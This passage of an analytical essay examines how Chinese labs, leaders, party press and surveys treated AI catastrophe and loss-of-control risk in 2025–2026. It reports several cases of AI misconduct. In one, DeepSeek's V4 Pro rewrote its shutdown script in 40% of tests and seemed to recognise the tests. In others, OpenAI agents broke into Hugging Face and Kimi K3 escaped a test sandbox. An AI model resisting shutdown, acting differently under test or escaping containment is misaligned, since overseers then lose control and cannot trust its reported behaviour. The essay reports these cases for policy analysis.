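- collusion between AI systems

For these dangers, they proposed "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The scientists at the Venice dialogue had asked for much the same thing ten months earlier. AI Frontiers notes that Chinese researchers had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to the spread of weapons knowledge.

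An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds ways to reduce the dangers. It follows what Zhou Bowen's lab calls the "AI-45° Law", the principle that development should stay near the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety. Zhou directs the lab and now also chairs the AI safety working group at TC260, which gives his lab a way to influence national standards.

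The claim about form predicts that Chinese labs do this work under other names. Apart from the 45° slogan, Shanghai AI Lab used the same categories as British and American evaluators and ran tests with UK AISI's software. But the lab is mainly a research institute, and its framework does not show that any company changed its practice.

Concordia AI later built a monitoring platform that covers 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarizes its first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform uses benchmarks to score each model's capability and safety on risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The capability score measures how much harm the model could do, and the safety score measures how well it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves safely. A model with a high capability score and a low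 safety score gets a high risk index.

Over the preceding year the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe, which explains much of the rise. Almost all models had poor safeguards. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions. On a test with 31 methods of tricking a model into breaking its rules, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

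Risk varied among both Chinese and Western companies. GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. xAI's Grok had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk. If heritage were the main influence on how carefully a company trains its models, xAI should not look worse than its Chinese competitors on loss of control, the danger closest to Song's argument.

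In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. This makes commercial sense, because a company can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and see the improvement at once, but nobody has a reliable way to make a model honest when it knows it is being tested. In its first report, Concordia AI used an honesty benchmark as an early warning for loss of control, and only four models scored above 80. The May 2026 finding describes the industry as a whole, so it is weak evidence about China in particular.

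In August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform three weeks earlier, so a change in method may explain part of the increase.

In February 2026 CAICT also added categories for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of them. Ding has partly withdrawn his earlier criticism of CAICT. He writes in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that he was wrong to say its benchmark had shrunk, because he had missed the tests of coding models.

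### From unguarded releases to an 81-page report

In mid-2026 Chinese companies were still releasing powerful models with few effective safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. The model was only a few months behind the best American ones in hacking and biology, but it refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks in either field. In July Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. It completed the simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Only four models, all closed, had completed that attack before.

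Z.AI changed course with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 came close to American models at hacking, and that Z.AI's models had found more than 2,400 security flaws in other people's software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Z.AI then released them in stages after security reviews. The delay is good evidence of concern, because it was a response to one specific danger and gave competitors time to catch up. It also gave defenders a little time, but in October Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for a popular web browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

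Moonshot made a different sacrifice by reducing the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lasts longer than a delay, because users can't recover an ability the model lacks by switching off a safeguard, though further training might restore it. It also makes the series of hacking lags harder to interpret. If Chinese companies deliberately make their models worse at hacking, a wide gap will partly reflect caution, not just weaker technology.

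Tencent released Hy4 on November 4. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company limited the cybersecurity data used to train the model to reduce the risk of misuse. Tencent then published an 81-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and dangers. Thorbecke writes that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in such a report. She also cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

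DeepSeek took the step most relevant to loss of control that month when it paid Concordia AI to assess a version of its V4 Pro model. DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro was less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas it examined, and that the model's safety had improved substantially. V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It had limited ability to copy or improve itself.

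The results were less reassuring when the evaluators tried to shut the model down. Without external guardrails, the filters that a company can place around a model, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases. Guardrails reduced this to 12%, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Concordia AI also found that the model often seemed to recognize the shutdown tests as tests, so it might behave better or worse in ordinary use.

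If the number 0813 is the version's date, as DeepSeek's numbers usually are, the assessment appeared more than three months after the model, so it could not have prevented or delayed the release. DeepSeek still took a risk by letting an outsider publish an embarrassing result about its product, and that counts for more than its signature on the 2024 pledge.

Two other steps are weaker evidence. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model, but it may have kept the more powerful version closed to charge for it. ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that grew out of a data team and whose work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data, but it describes no work related to catastrophe.

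Much of this record depends on Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework, runs the monitoring platform and was paid by DeepSeek. It has an interest in showing that Chinese safety work is making progress. The China Media Project complains that "well-connected groups" like Concordia AI amplify China's promises, and wants to measure those promises against what people can observe. That is sensible, but many of Concordia AI's own results reflect badly on Chinese companies, as do the British and American tests of Kimi K3.

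### Did practice rise with capability?

Chinese companies acted on safety, but late and unevenly. They signed pledges in December 2024 and took most of their more demanding steps between August and November 2026. For most of the time in between, their statements about safety went well beyond what they did.

The lag behind American models cannot account for the timing, since Epoch AI's index shows that it did not narrow between October 2025 and May 2026, and Raschka's later figure is similar. The absolute level of capability fits better, because companies began to delay or restrict models soon after those models became able to carry out long attacks on their own. The regulators' growing interest also fits the dates. China's officials issued guidelines on agents in May 2026 and a stronger safety framework in September, and Thorbecke mentions recent plans for legislation covering the whole life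 cycle of AI. A company that expects rules may prefer to act before they arrive, whether or not its managers fear a catastrophe.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the July conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier labs generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Tencent's and DeepSeek's reports in November went beyond compliance, because the frameworks that mention frontier risks are voluntary. The reports also contradict the strong claim's prediction that Chinese labs would skip tests for catastrophic dangers. They include tests of whether a model will resist being shut down, which labs would not run merely to satisfy censors.

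The moderate claim has more support. Chinese companies published less than OpenAI or Anthropic, and they released models that refused almost nothing. Several people at the Shanghai conference blamed American restrictions on computing power, which leave Chinese labs with less of it for testing. Almost every AI researcher Lawfare's writers spoke to in China also complained about computing power. A shortage can explain why a lab does little safety research, but it is a poor excuse for not testing at all. UK AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Building the tests and hiring people to interpret the results costs far more, but Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI had already done some of that work.

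Most of the steps also concern hacking, the danger that governments and customers notice first. A large cyberattack might cause a catastrophe, but most would not, and fear of criminals has little bearing on Song's argument. DeepSeek's assessment and the outside evaluations in Tencent's report are better evidence of attention to catastrophe than Z.AI's delay, even though Z.AI probably gave up more.

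### What company leaders say

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, talks about both competition and danger. In June 2026 he told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Mythos had worried the White House enough that it created what amounts to a licensing system for frontier models.

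Thorbecke reports that Tang has since called for countries to cooperate on AI that recursively improves itself, to make it safe "for all the world" and not just one country. He appears to assume that such systems are coming. The phrase "all the world" could echo *tianxia*, though heads of American labs say similar things, and Tang's proposal is much vaguer than Zhao Tingyang's world authority.

Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as a way for defenders to find flaws before criminals do. Tencent (2026) similarly described its plan to publish Hy4's weights and system cards as part of its commitment to responsible open-source development. Neither company treats safety as a reason to stop releasing open models. Later in November, Tencent's Hunyuan team, including its chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu, answered questions on Reddit for two hours. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen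 Models* reports that the team is investing heavily in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and wants its next model to be much bigger.

Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found the scientists' dialogues, expects progress to be slower. In a December 2025 lecture, he predicted that truly autonomous AGI would take 15 to 20 years, because it also requires advances in robotics and in combining AI with biology. But he warned that deception by models was becoming more prominent, and that the threat of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium".

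## 2025 and 2026: what China's leaders and party press say

Executives like Tang Jie and scientists like Ya-Qin Zhang speak mostly for themselves, while the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, speak for the party. Officials throughout China repeat these leaders' wording, so even a short new phrase about AI in a leader's speech matters. But aides edit the speeches carefully, so the speeches rarely show how worried the speaker is.

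A Chinese diplomat had described loss of control well before Xi did. In July 2023, on the day Zeng Yi warned the UN Security Council about extinction, China's ambassador Zhang Jun told the council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to quotations MIRI collected. Chinese labs were then far behind the frontier, so an official could evidently mention the danger even when China had no dangerous models of its own. In 2025 and 2026, more senior people mentioned it, and they were more specific.

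### 2025: a gray rhino and a professor's slide

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier in charge of science and technology, told foreign politicians and executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025, that reckless competition between countries over AI would produce a "gray rhino", a likely and serious threat that people neglect. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* interprets the speech as a sign of growing concern, because top officials seldom call a specific risk a gray rhino, and when they did so in finance, concrete government action tended to follow.

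The danger in these remarks, though, is the race itself and not a machine that escapes control. China's labs were behind America's and its government objected to American export controls, so Ding had reason to criticize an unrestrained race whatever he thought of AI. He also aimed his imagery at foreigners rather than drawing on Confucius, saying he wanted AI to become Ali Baba's treasure cave and not Pandora's box.

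At home, China's leaders were treating AI as another possible source of large-scale harm. Five weeks after Davos, Xi led a Politburo study session on making China safer. The session placed AI safety under public security, alongside natural disasters, industrial accidents, food and drugs. It called for preventing harm rather than only responding to it. The government's new national emergency plan, released the same week, lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, beside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Neither the session nor the plan seems to have specified which dangers of AI the leaders had in mind. Still, the government already plans for epidemics routinely, so it doesn't need a new philosophy to start planning for AI.

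Li Qiang, the premier and China's second-ranking official, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that July. He said that the risks of AI were attracting widespread attention and that humanity should always control it. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, found his main messages very similar to those of his speech a year earlier. Between the two speeches, DeepSeek had released R1 and Chinese labs had come within months of the frontier. Li's speech gave no sign that this progress had made China's leaders more worried.

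Zheng Nanning, the professor who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, was more explicit at the same conference. He devoted one slide to safety and argued that AI already shows some capacity to improve itself. Once it is in charge of its own training, he said, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that a company or country that rushes to deploy AI may gain a temporary strategic advantage but will probably weaken human oversight.

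Zheng had not spoken publicly about these dangers before. His speech is evidence that the leaders were taking advice from someone who worries about runaway self-improvement, though outsiders don't know whether he told the Politburo the same thing. Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, also met Geoffrey Hinton that month. According to the official account, Chen said the city was coordinating development with safety, a standard thing for a party secretary to tell visitors.

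### January to July 2026: Xi mentions loss of control

On January 9, 2026, People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"), a conversation between Peng Fei, one of its commentators, and Zeng Yi, who was much more worried than the party's leaders had sounded. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), appeared in February with the headline "Better slow than sorry". The editors introduced it with an open letter calling for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence, and presented Zeng's view that safety should come first. They added a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily their own.

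Xi raised the subject the same month in a Politburo study session, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. She writes that he "sounded the alarm", but about future technologies in general. As far as she knows, he first spoke publicly about losing control of AI in particular in July.

Some of the party press was less alarmed in these months. In June, *Hongqi Wengao*, a party theory magazine, published three scholars on AI under the title *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?"). One of them, Yang Jianlei, counts panic about machines replacing humans as a misconception, along with the belief that algorithms can solve everything. He warns that such errors could lead to strategic misjudgment. He sees AI as a tool that extends human abilities and has no consciousness or values of its own.

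Song suggested that people in China could accept AI as one more super-being, perhaps even as a friend. Yang's article is a good example of Chinese calm, but he is calm because he thinks AI is not a being at all. He supports this with Marx's theory that a society's tools show how far its productive forces have developed. If party theorists play down the danger for Marxist reasons, their calm is not evidence of a Confucian or Daoist effect.

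On July 17 Xi gave the opening speech at WAIC, which he had never attended before. His audience included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Thailand and Cambodia, and the UN secretary-general. The first of his four opening questions for humanity was "How to get along with thinking machines?" In the full text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), risk is the second of four themes, after innovation and before cultural diversity and global governance. Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

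Xi said nothing more about loss of control. He did not describe how it might happen, or mention catastrophe or extinction. Far more of the speech is about open-source AI, growth, and help for developing countries, including 5,000 training places and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps "always under human control" but omits the sentence about loss of control. The omission may mean little, because the ministry cut most of the closing passage containing that sentence, though it evidently did not consider the sentence the main news.

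Xi spoke of the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI (内生和衍生), a technical phrase that suggests his speechwriters had read the regulators' work. TC260 uses the second term, 衍生, for its "derivative" risks. These include both falling demand for labor and an AI competing with humanity for control, so it is unclear from the phrase which of the two worried him.

### An old saying about change

Just before he asked for measures against loss of control, Xi quoted an ancient saying: "A man of wisdom adapts to changes; a man of knowledge acts by circumstances." It comes from *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, an account of a Han dynasty debate about government monopolies.

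This complicates Song's suggestion that openness to change is one reason for Chinese calm. Xi used the same attitude as a reason to act, arguing that governments have to keep revising their safeguards because AI is advancing at "a staggering speed". Three weeks later, Meng Fanzhe, a People's Daily commentator, closed an article with the same saying, also to argue for better rules.

Xi's speech partly fits Song's argument, since he takes the machine age for granted and asks only how people should live in it. But Song needed the acceptance of change to reduce fear of AI, and Xi uses it here to introduce a warning. The quotation also doesn't show that tradition caused the warning. Chinese leaders often quote the classics in speeches, and Xi's aides could have found a line to support almost any policy.

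The horse is the more revealing image. Xi wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop with both speed and stability, and party writers adopted the phrase at once. It recalls Zhang Jun's runaway horse of 2023. A horse can throw its rider, so the image allows for danger, but it also implies that a human should hold the reins, which doesn't fit Song's companions and immortals.

### The party press after the Hugging Face break-in

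Within days of the speech, OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Xi had probably finished his text before this became known, so the incident is unlikely to explain his remark about loss of control, though it does explain the tone of what followed.

On July 24, the website of *Qiushi*, the party's leading theory journal, published an article by Zhong Yan called *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame for a Possible Loss of Control of AI?"). Zhong writes that "what people have long worried about has finally happened" and compares the agents to a student who breaks out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. He retells Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the planet into paper clips because it has no other goal. He explains that an AI can be dangerous without malice, since it can combine hundreds of small and apparently harmless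 steps into a plan its designers never imagined. He cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of completely losing control and quotes the skeptic Yann LeCun. He concludes that more and more people consider the risk real and no longer science fiction.

Zhong understands the problem much as Western safety researchers do. He also uses it to criticize the United States, blaming its market-led policy for the incident. This criticism became less convincing in August, when, according to The Straits Times, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at UK AISI.

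Meng's article in People's Daily, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Riding the Fine Steed of AI Well"), appeared on August 6. He takes the break-in as proof that governance has fallen behind technology, and lists China's responses, including work on a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. The guardrails of several closed models stopped them from helping Hugging Face analyze the attack, so its engineers used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Meng concludes from this that openness makes AI safer, since more people can look for flaws, a lesson that suits Chinese companies. He does not mention that GLM-5.2 could help partly because it refused so little, which would have made it equally useful to an attacker.

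Two weeks later the same newspaper published *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* ("Let the Fine Steed of AI Run Fast and Steadily"), by Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong of a provincial center for the study of Xi's thought. They write that AI development needs both speed and stability, since it would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. They mention loss of control as a danger once, in a list with hallucination, faulty data and harmful content, and say all of these might disturb social order and eventually harm human well-being. They write more urgently about competition, warning that a country that is one step slow may end up at the mercy of others. This is an example of what the strong claim calls an empty formula, a phrase included because the leader used it and not because the argument needs it.

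The most thoughtful response to Xi's questions came from Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the Questions of the Age on AI"), a set of essays from the party magazine *Qunzhong*. Tang believes AI already exceeds the best human minds in logic, and he asks whether people can remain rulers of the world. He thinks people still have an advantage in intuition, morality, emotion and taste, but leaves open whether AI will acquire these too. He also thinks AI mirrors human thought, including the deception, hatred and war in today's world. Until people treat one another humanely, he writes, their relationship with AI will be complicated and dangerous.

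This is the best evidence in the party press for the claim about form. Like the philosophers in Song's book, Tang thinks people must improve themselves before they can live well with AI. But he draws an uneasy conclusion from that premise, and the thinker he cites is Marx. He also calls humans the most intelligent of all creatures (万物之灵), a phrase from the *Book of Documents*, a Confucian classic. Song had argued that Confucianism does not set humans above everything else.

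### September 2026: American warnings meet a cold reception

On September 8 Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared an out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by People's Daily, covered the report under a headline about a "Doomsday Warning". The excerpt that Cowhig (2026) translates in *2026* relays the researchers' fears without mocking them.

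When Anthropic's chief executive called for AI development to slow down, the Global Times attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic, in the words of a Straits Times headline. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), also in The Straits Times, says that China rejected what it saw as American "fearmongering". Ведомости's *NYT* (2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times report, likewise describes Chinese officials and technology executives as wary of American experts' warnings. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA says Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

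In an essay published on September 13, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put threats to social stability first, according to Thorbecke's summary. These included deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare". Cyberthreats came second, particularly the theft of sensitive and personal information. Chen warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, but he did not mention human extinction.

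Chen's essay supports the moderate claim that officials give catastrophe less weight, but not strongly, because his ministry deals with spies and subversion. A security minister in any country would probably begin with those. His fear of American models also has an obvious explanation, since he was writing about a rival's hacking tools.

The rejection of "fearmongering" is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Someone may believe that AI could escape control and still oppose a slowdown proposed by the leading company, because the slowdown might preserve its lead. Much the same editorial could come from someone who doubts the danger or someone who distrusts those warning about it. The Straits Times also reported that President Trump had dismissed the warnings, in his case to protect America's lead over China. If the leaders of both countries dismissed the same warnings around the same time,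 the Chinese dismissal can be explained without Confucian heritage.

### November 2026: human survival in *Qiushi*

Two months later, on November 16, the party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a similar warning. The article said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an online post about Chinese views of AI, describes the article and the reactions to it. Matt Sheehan, co-author of the Carnegie study of China's second safety framework, calls the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

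Some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The usual translation of "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb exploding, while 爆发 can also mean an outbreak or a surge. The author may therefore not have meant a machine that redesigns itself repeatedly within days or weeks. But the two readings differ only in how quickly the danger would arrive. In both, the AI's goals conflict with what people want and its power threatens their survival.

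The article did not call for AI development to slow down. Meanwhile, leading Chinese companies were working toward systems that might cause such an explosion. Zhipu (Z.AI) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

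Three days after the article appeared, Xi met Trump at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said the two had agreed "to do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that both wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

The military point extends Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Both promises limit what people hand over to machines, which is easier to agree on than how to stop a machine from taking control without permission. A Chinese diplomat at the United Nations had also urged caution with military AI in September, because he feared miscalculation and an arms race. Such an agreement could prevent a catastrophic war, but a leader could sign it without having thought about misaligned AI.

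### Do the leaders share the worry?

The table shows how the main danger varied with the speaker and the audience.

| Date | Speaker or outlet | Audience | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang | Foreign leaders and executives | Reckless competition between countries |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang | WAIC | General risks; AI should stay under human control |
| January 2026 | Xi Jinping | The Politburo | Future technologies in general |
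| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | WAIC and foreign heads of government | Inherent and secondary risks, abuse, loss of control |
| September 2026 | Chen Yixin | Readers of a government outlet | Social instability, then cyberthreats |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* | Party officials and theorists | AI with its own goals threatening human survival |

Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders worry about alignment the way safety researchers do. Writing in DigiChina about Xi's July speech, she notes that "controllable" has had several meanings in Chinese policy, including a preference for domestic technology. She thinks the new reference to loss of control probably means AI systems that misbehave, and that "inherent" risks may refer to flaws in the design of models. But an essay published in the party's top theory journal the day before the speech described human control more broadly, to include preserving people's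 judgment and power in a world full of AI, which can be a concern even if AI systems don't misbehave.

Sheehan was judging a different text, four months later, so the two contradict each other less directly than it might seem. An AI with goals that conflict with human expectations is close to a textbook definition of misalignment. The November article therefore resolves part of Arcesati's doubt, at least about what the party's theorists are prepared to print, but it does not establish what the leaders believe. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and they have grounds to, since in June *Hongqi Wengao* had told the same kind of reader that AI is not another mind. The date is also suspicious, because an article about human survival would have been useful preparation for a meeting with Trump at which AI was on the agenda.

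Xiaomeng Lu of the consulting firm Eurasia Group takes a view between these two. She says leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. In July Xi gave it prominence, and a few days earlier he had also discussed it in more depth at a national science conference. Lu calls this a "subtle but meaningful" shift and leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the shift to lead to stricter testing before release, although Xi also recommitted China to open-source AI.

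Lu's reading fits the texts best. Only a very strict standard would dismiss all of them as formulas. Xi's remark might be a formula by itself, and Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong certainly turned it into one. But Zhong explained how an AI with no malice could cause a disaster, and *Qiushi*, which is written for the people who run the country, then published a warning about human survival. The strong claim is inconsistent with both. The moderate claim is consistent with the texts, since no leader has personally and publicly spoken of extinction, and the minister responsible for state security put other things first. But this reticence would support the claim only if it exceeded that of foreign leaders with equally advanced labs. The only such leader is Trump, and he did not sound more worried than Xi.

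The texts sound more like the party than like the classics. Xi's speeches include two or three old sayings and a mention of a horse. The texts draw mostly on Bostrom and Hinton to explain why AI is dangerous, and on Marx to explain why it is not. The main exception is the call for people to improve themselves, which came from Tang, who is a professor and not a leader.

The progress of AI explains the timing better than cultural heritage does, but the fit is imperfect. Lu thinks officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese labs lagged, and took it more seriously as the labs approached the frontier. If that were the whole explanation, Li Qiang should have sounded more concerned in July 2025, six months after R1. The leaders were at least a year behind the labs, and also behind TC260, which in 2024 had described an AI seizing control. Experts and drafters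 in a bureaucracy often try out an idea before a leader risks saying it, so the silence of top leaders in 2024 and 2025 is poor evidence of what officials elsewhere in the Chinese state thought.

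## 2022 to 2026: what surveys of Chinese opinion show

Surveys are a better guide to public opinion than speeches and party journals, and they contain the best evidence for the moderate claim that East Asian heritage lowers concern about catastrophe. *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports a poll by the firm Edelman in which 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

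These questions are about AI in general, though, and someone who trusts a chatbot today may still fear what later systems could do. Few pollsters have asked people in China whether AI threatens humanity. The two most relevant surveys covered students at elite universities and people with some interest in AI, so we don't know what the Chinese public as a whole thinks.

### A thousand students in Beijing

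In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University (*Survey*, 2024). They used each university's "Treehole", an online forum open only to current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan. They took most of their questions from American polls, especially one by the think tank Rethink Priorities (Elsey and Moss, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023).

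The table compares the answers. The American figures come from that poll, except those on a threat to the human race, which YouGov collected in 2023.

| Question | Students in Beijing, 2024 | American adults, 2023 | Main difference between the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7.5% no | 48% more good, 31% more harm | Americans could also choose an even balance |
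| Should the world pause large AI systems for six months? | 35.2% yes, 43.3% no | 51% yes, 25% no | The American question mentioned the open letter that had called for a pause |
| Do you worry about AI's effects in your daily life? | 31.2% worried; 49.1% somewhat or not at all | 72% little or not at all | Same wording, in translation |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85.3% yes, 6.0% no | 70% yes, 21% no | Americans were judging federal regulation |
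| Will AI become more intelligent than humans? | 50% yes, 32.6% no | 67% at least moderately likely | Agreement in China, likelihood in America |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17.3% yes, 63.7% no | 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely | Agreement in China, likelihood in America |
| What is most likely to cause human extinction? | AI came last | AI came last | Almost none |

17% of the students agreed that AI could be an extinction-level threat, and 44% of the Americans thought a threat to the human race was at least somewhat likely. The moderate claim predicts a gap of that size, but this gap is a poor measure of the difference between the two countries because it compares students at China's two best universities with American adults of all ages. The published question also asks how worried the students were, while the results give the share who agreed that AI could be such a threat,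 which someone can believe without worrying about it.

The year of the survey also matters, because American concern was high in the spring of 2023, soon after the open letter. That April, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36% in a smaller YouGov poll at the end of 2024, closer to the date of the student survey. The American share most comparable to the students' 17% may therefore be well below 44%.

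The students' greater doubt that AI will surpass human intelligence explains a little of the 27-point gap. Suppose that only people who expect superhuman AI see AI as a threat to humanity. Then about 35% of the students who expected it saw a threat (17.3/50), compared with 66% of such Americans (44/67). If 67% of the students had expected superhuman AI, and the same share of them had seen a threat, the total would have been 23%, only 6 points higher. Even that may overstate the effect, because some of the Americans who called superhuman AI "moderately likely" would probably have chosen the neutral answer on the students' scale. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the wording, the choice of students or a stronger belief that people can keep AI under control. That belief could come from cultural heritage, but it could also come from trust in the government.

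Other answers fit less well with the idea that Chinese people are calm about AI. The question about daily life is the only one that Corvino and Li say they copied exactly, and on it the students seem to have been more worried than the Americans. The students were about to enter a difficult job market, which gave them reason to worry. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risk was most concerning, existential risk was the second most common answer, behind surveillance and loss of privacy (26.6%) and ahead of misinformation, inequality and bias.

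AI came last among the causes of extinction in both countries. Elsey and Moss estimated that 4% of Americans would choose it as the most likely cause, against 42% for nuclear war. Many Americans fear AI, but few seem to treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. If concern means something that affects how people vote or what they demand, the two countries may be closer than the answers about likelihood suggest.

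About 178 of these 1,028 students thought AI could threaten humanity. That is a minority, but it is more than the strong claim predicts, which is that surveys will find almost nobody in China who fears catastrophe.

### Higher figures from Zeng Yi's surveys

Zeng and Sun had found much more fear three years earlier. Their online questionnaire, shared through WeChat, received 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, about 29% of them from people who worked in AI. Of the respondents, 68.4% thought strong AI, defined as AI at or above the human level, would pose an existential risk, yet 77.1% wanted people to develop it. Those shares add up to 145.5%, so at least 45.5% held both views if everyone answered both questions. When respondents described the risks in their own words, their most common worry was that people would be unable to control strong AI.

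Chinese opinion probably did not become four times calmer between 2021 and 2024. Zeng and Sun asked people to imagine that strong AI existed and then say whether it would be dangerous. Corvino and Li asked about AI in general, so a student who thought AI would never be very capable could disagree. In the earlier notation, the 2021 question was about *q* and the 2024 question was closer to *pq*. The respondents also differed. People who fill in a long questionnaire on strong AI because a friend in the field sent it to them have probably thought about the subject more than most students.

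If the claim about form is right, wording should change Chinese answers more than foreign ones. These two surveys show a very large effect, but Americans are sensitive to wording too. Elsey and Moss obtained lower estimates than YouGov when they asked about extinction within a fixed period, such as the next 10 or 50 years. A test would require using the same pair of wordings in both countries, which nobody seems to have tried.

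Zeng and three colleagues ran a second survey within a week of the March 2023 open letter. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) gives the answers of 566 people from most Chinese provinces:

- 33.0% supported a six-month pause, either for systems more powerful than GPT-4 or for all large models
- 30.6% opposed a pause
- 29.5% thought a pause would have no effect

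In a YouGov poll from the same year, between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause. But a third of the Chinese sample also supported one, which is a lot for a policy their government had never proposed. The third option makes the comparison difficult too, because someone who thinks a pause is futile may be as frightened as someone who wants one. Some respondents mentioned catastrophe when they explained their views, including the enslavement of humanity and the destruction of the world.

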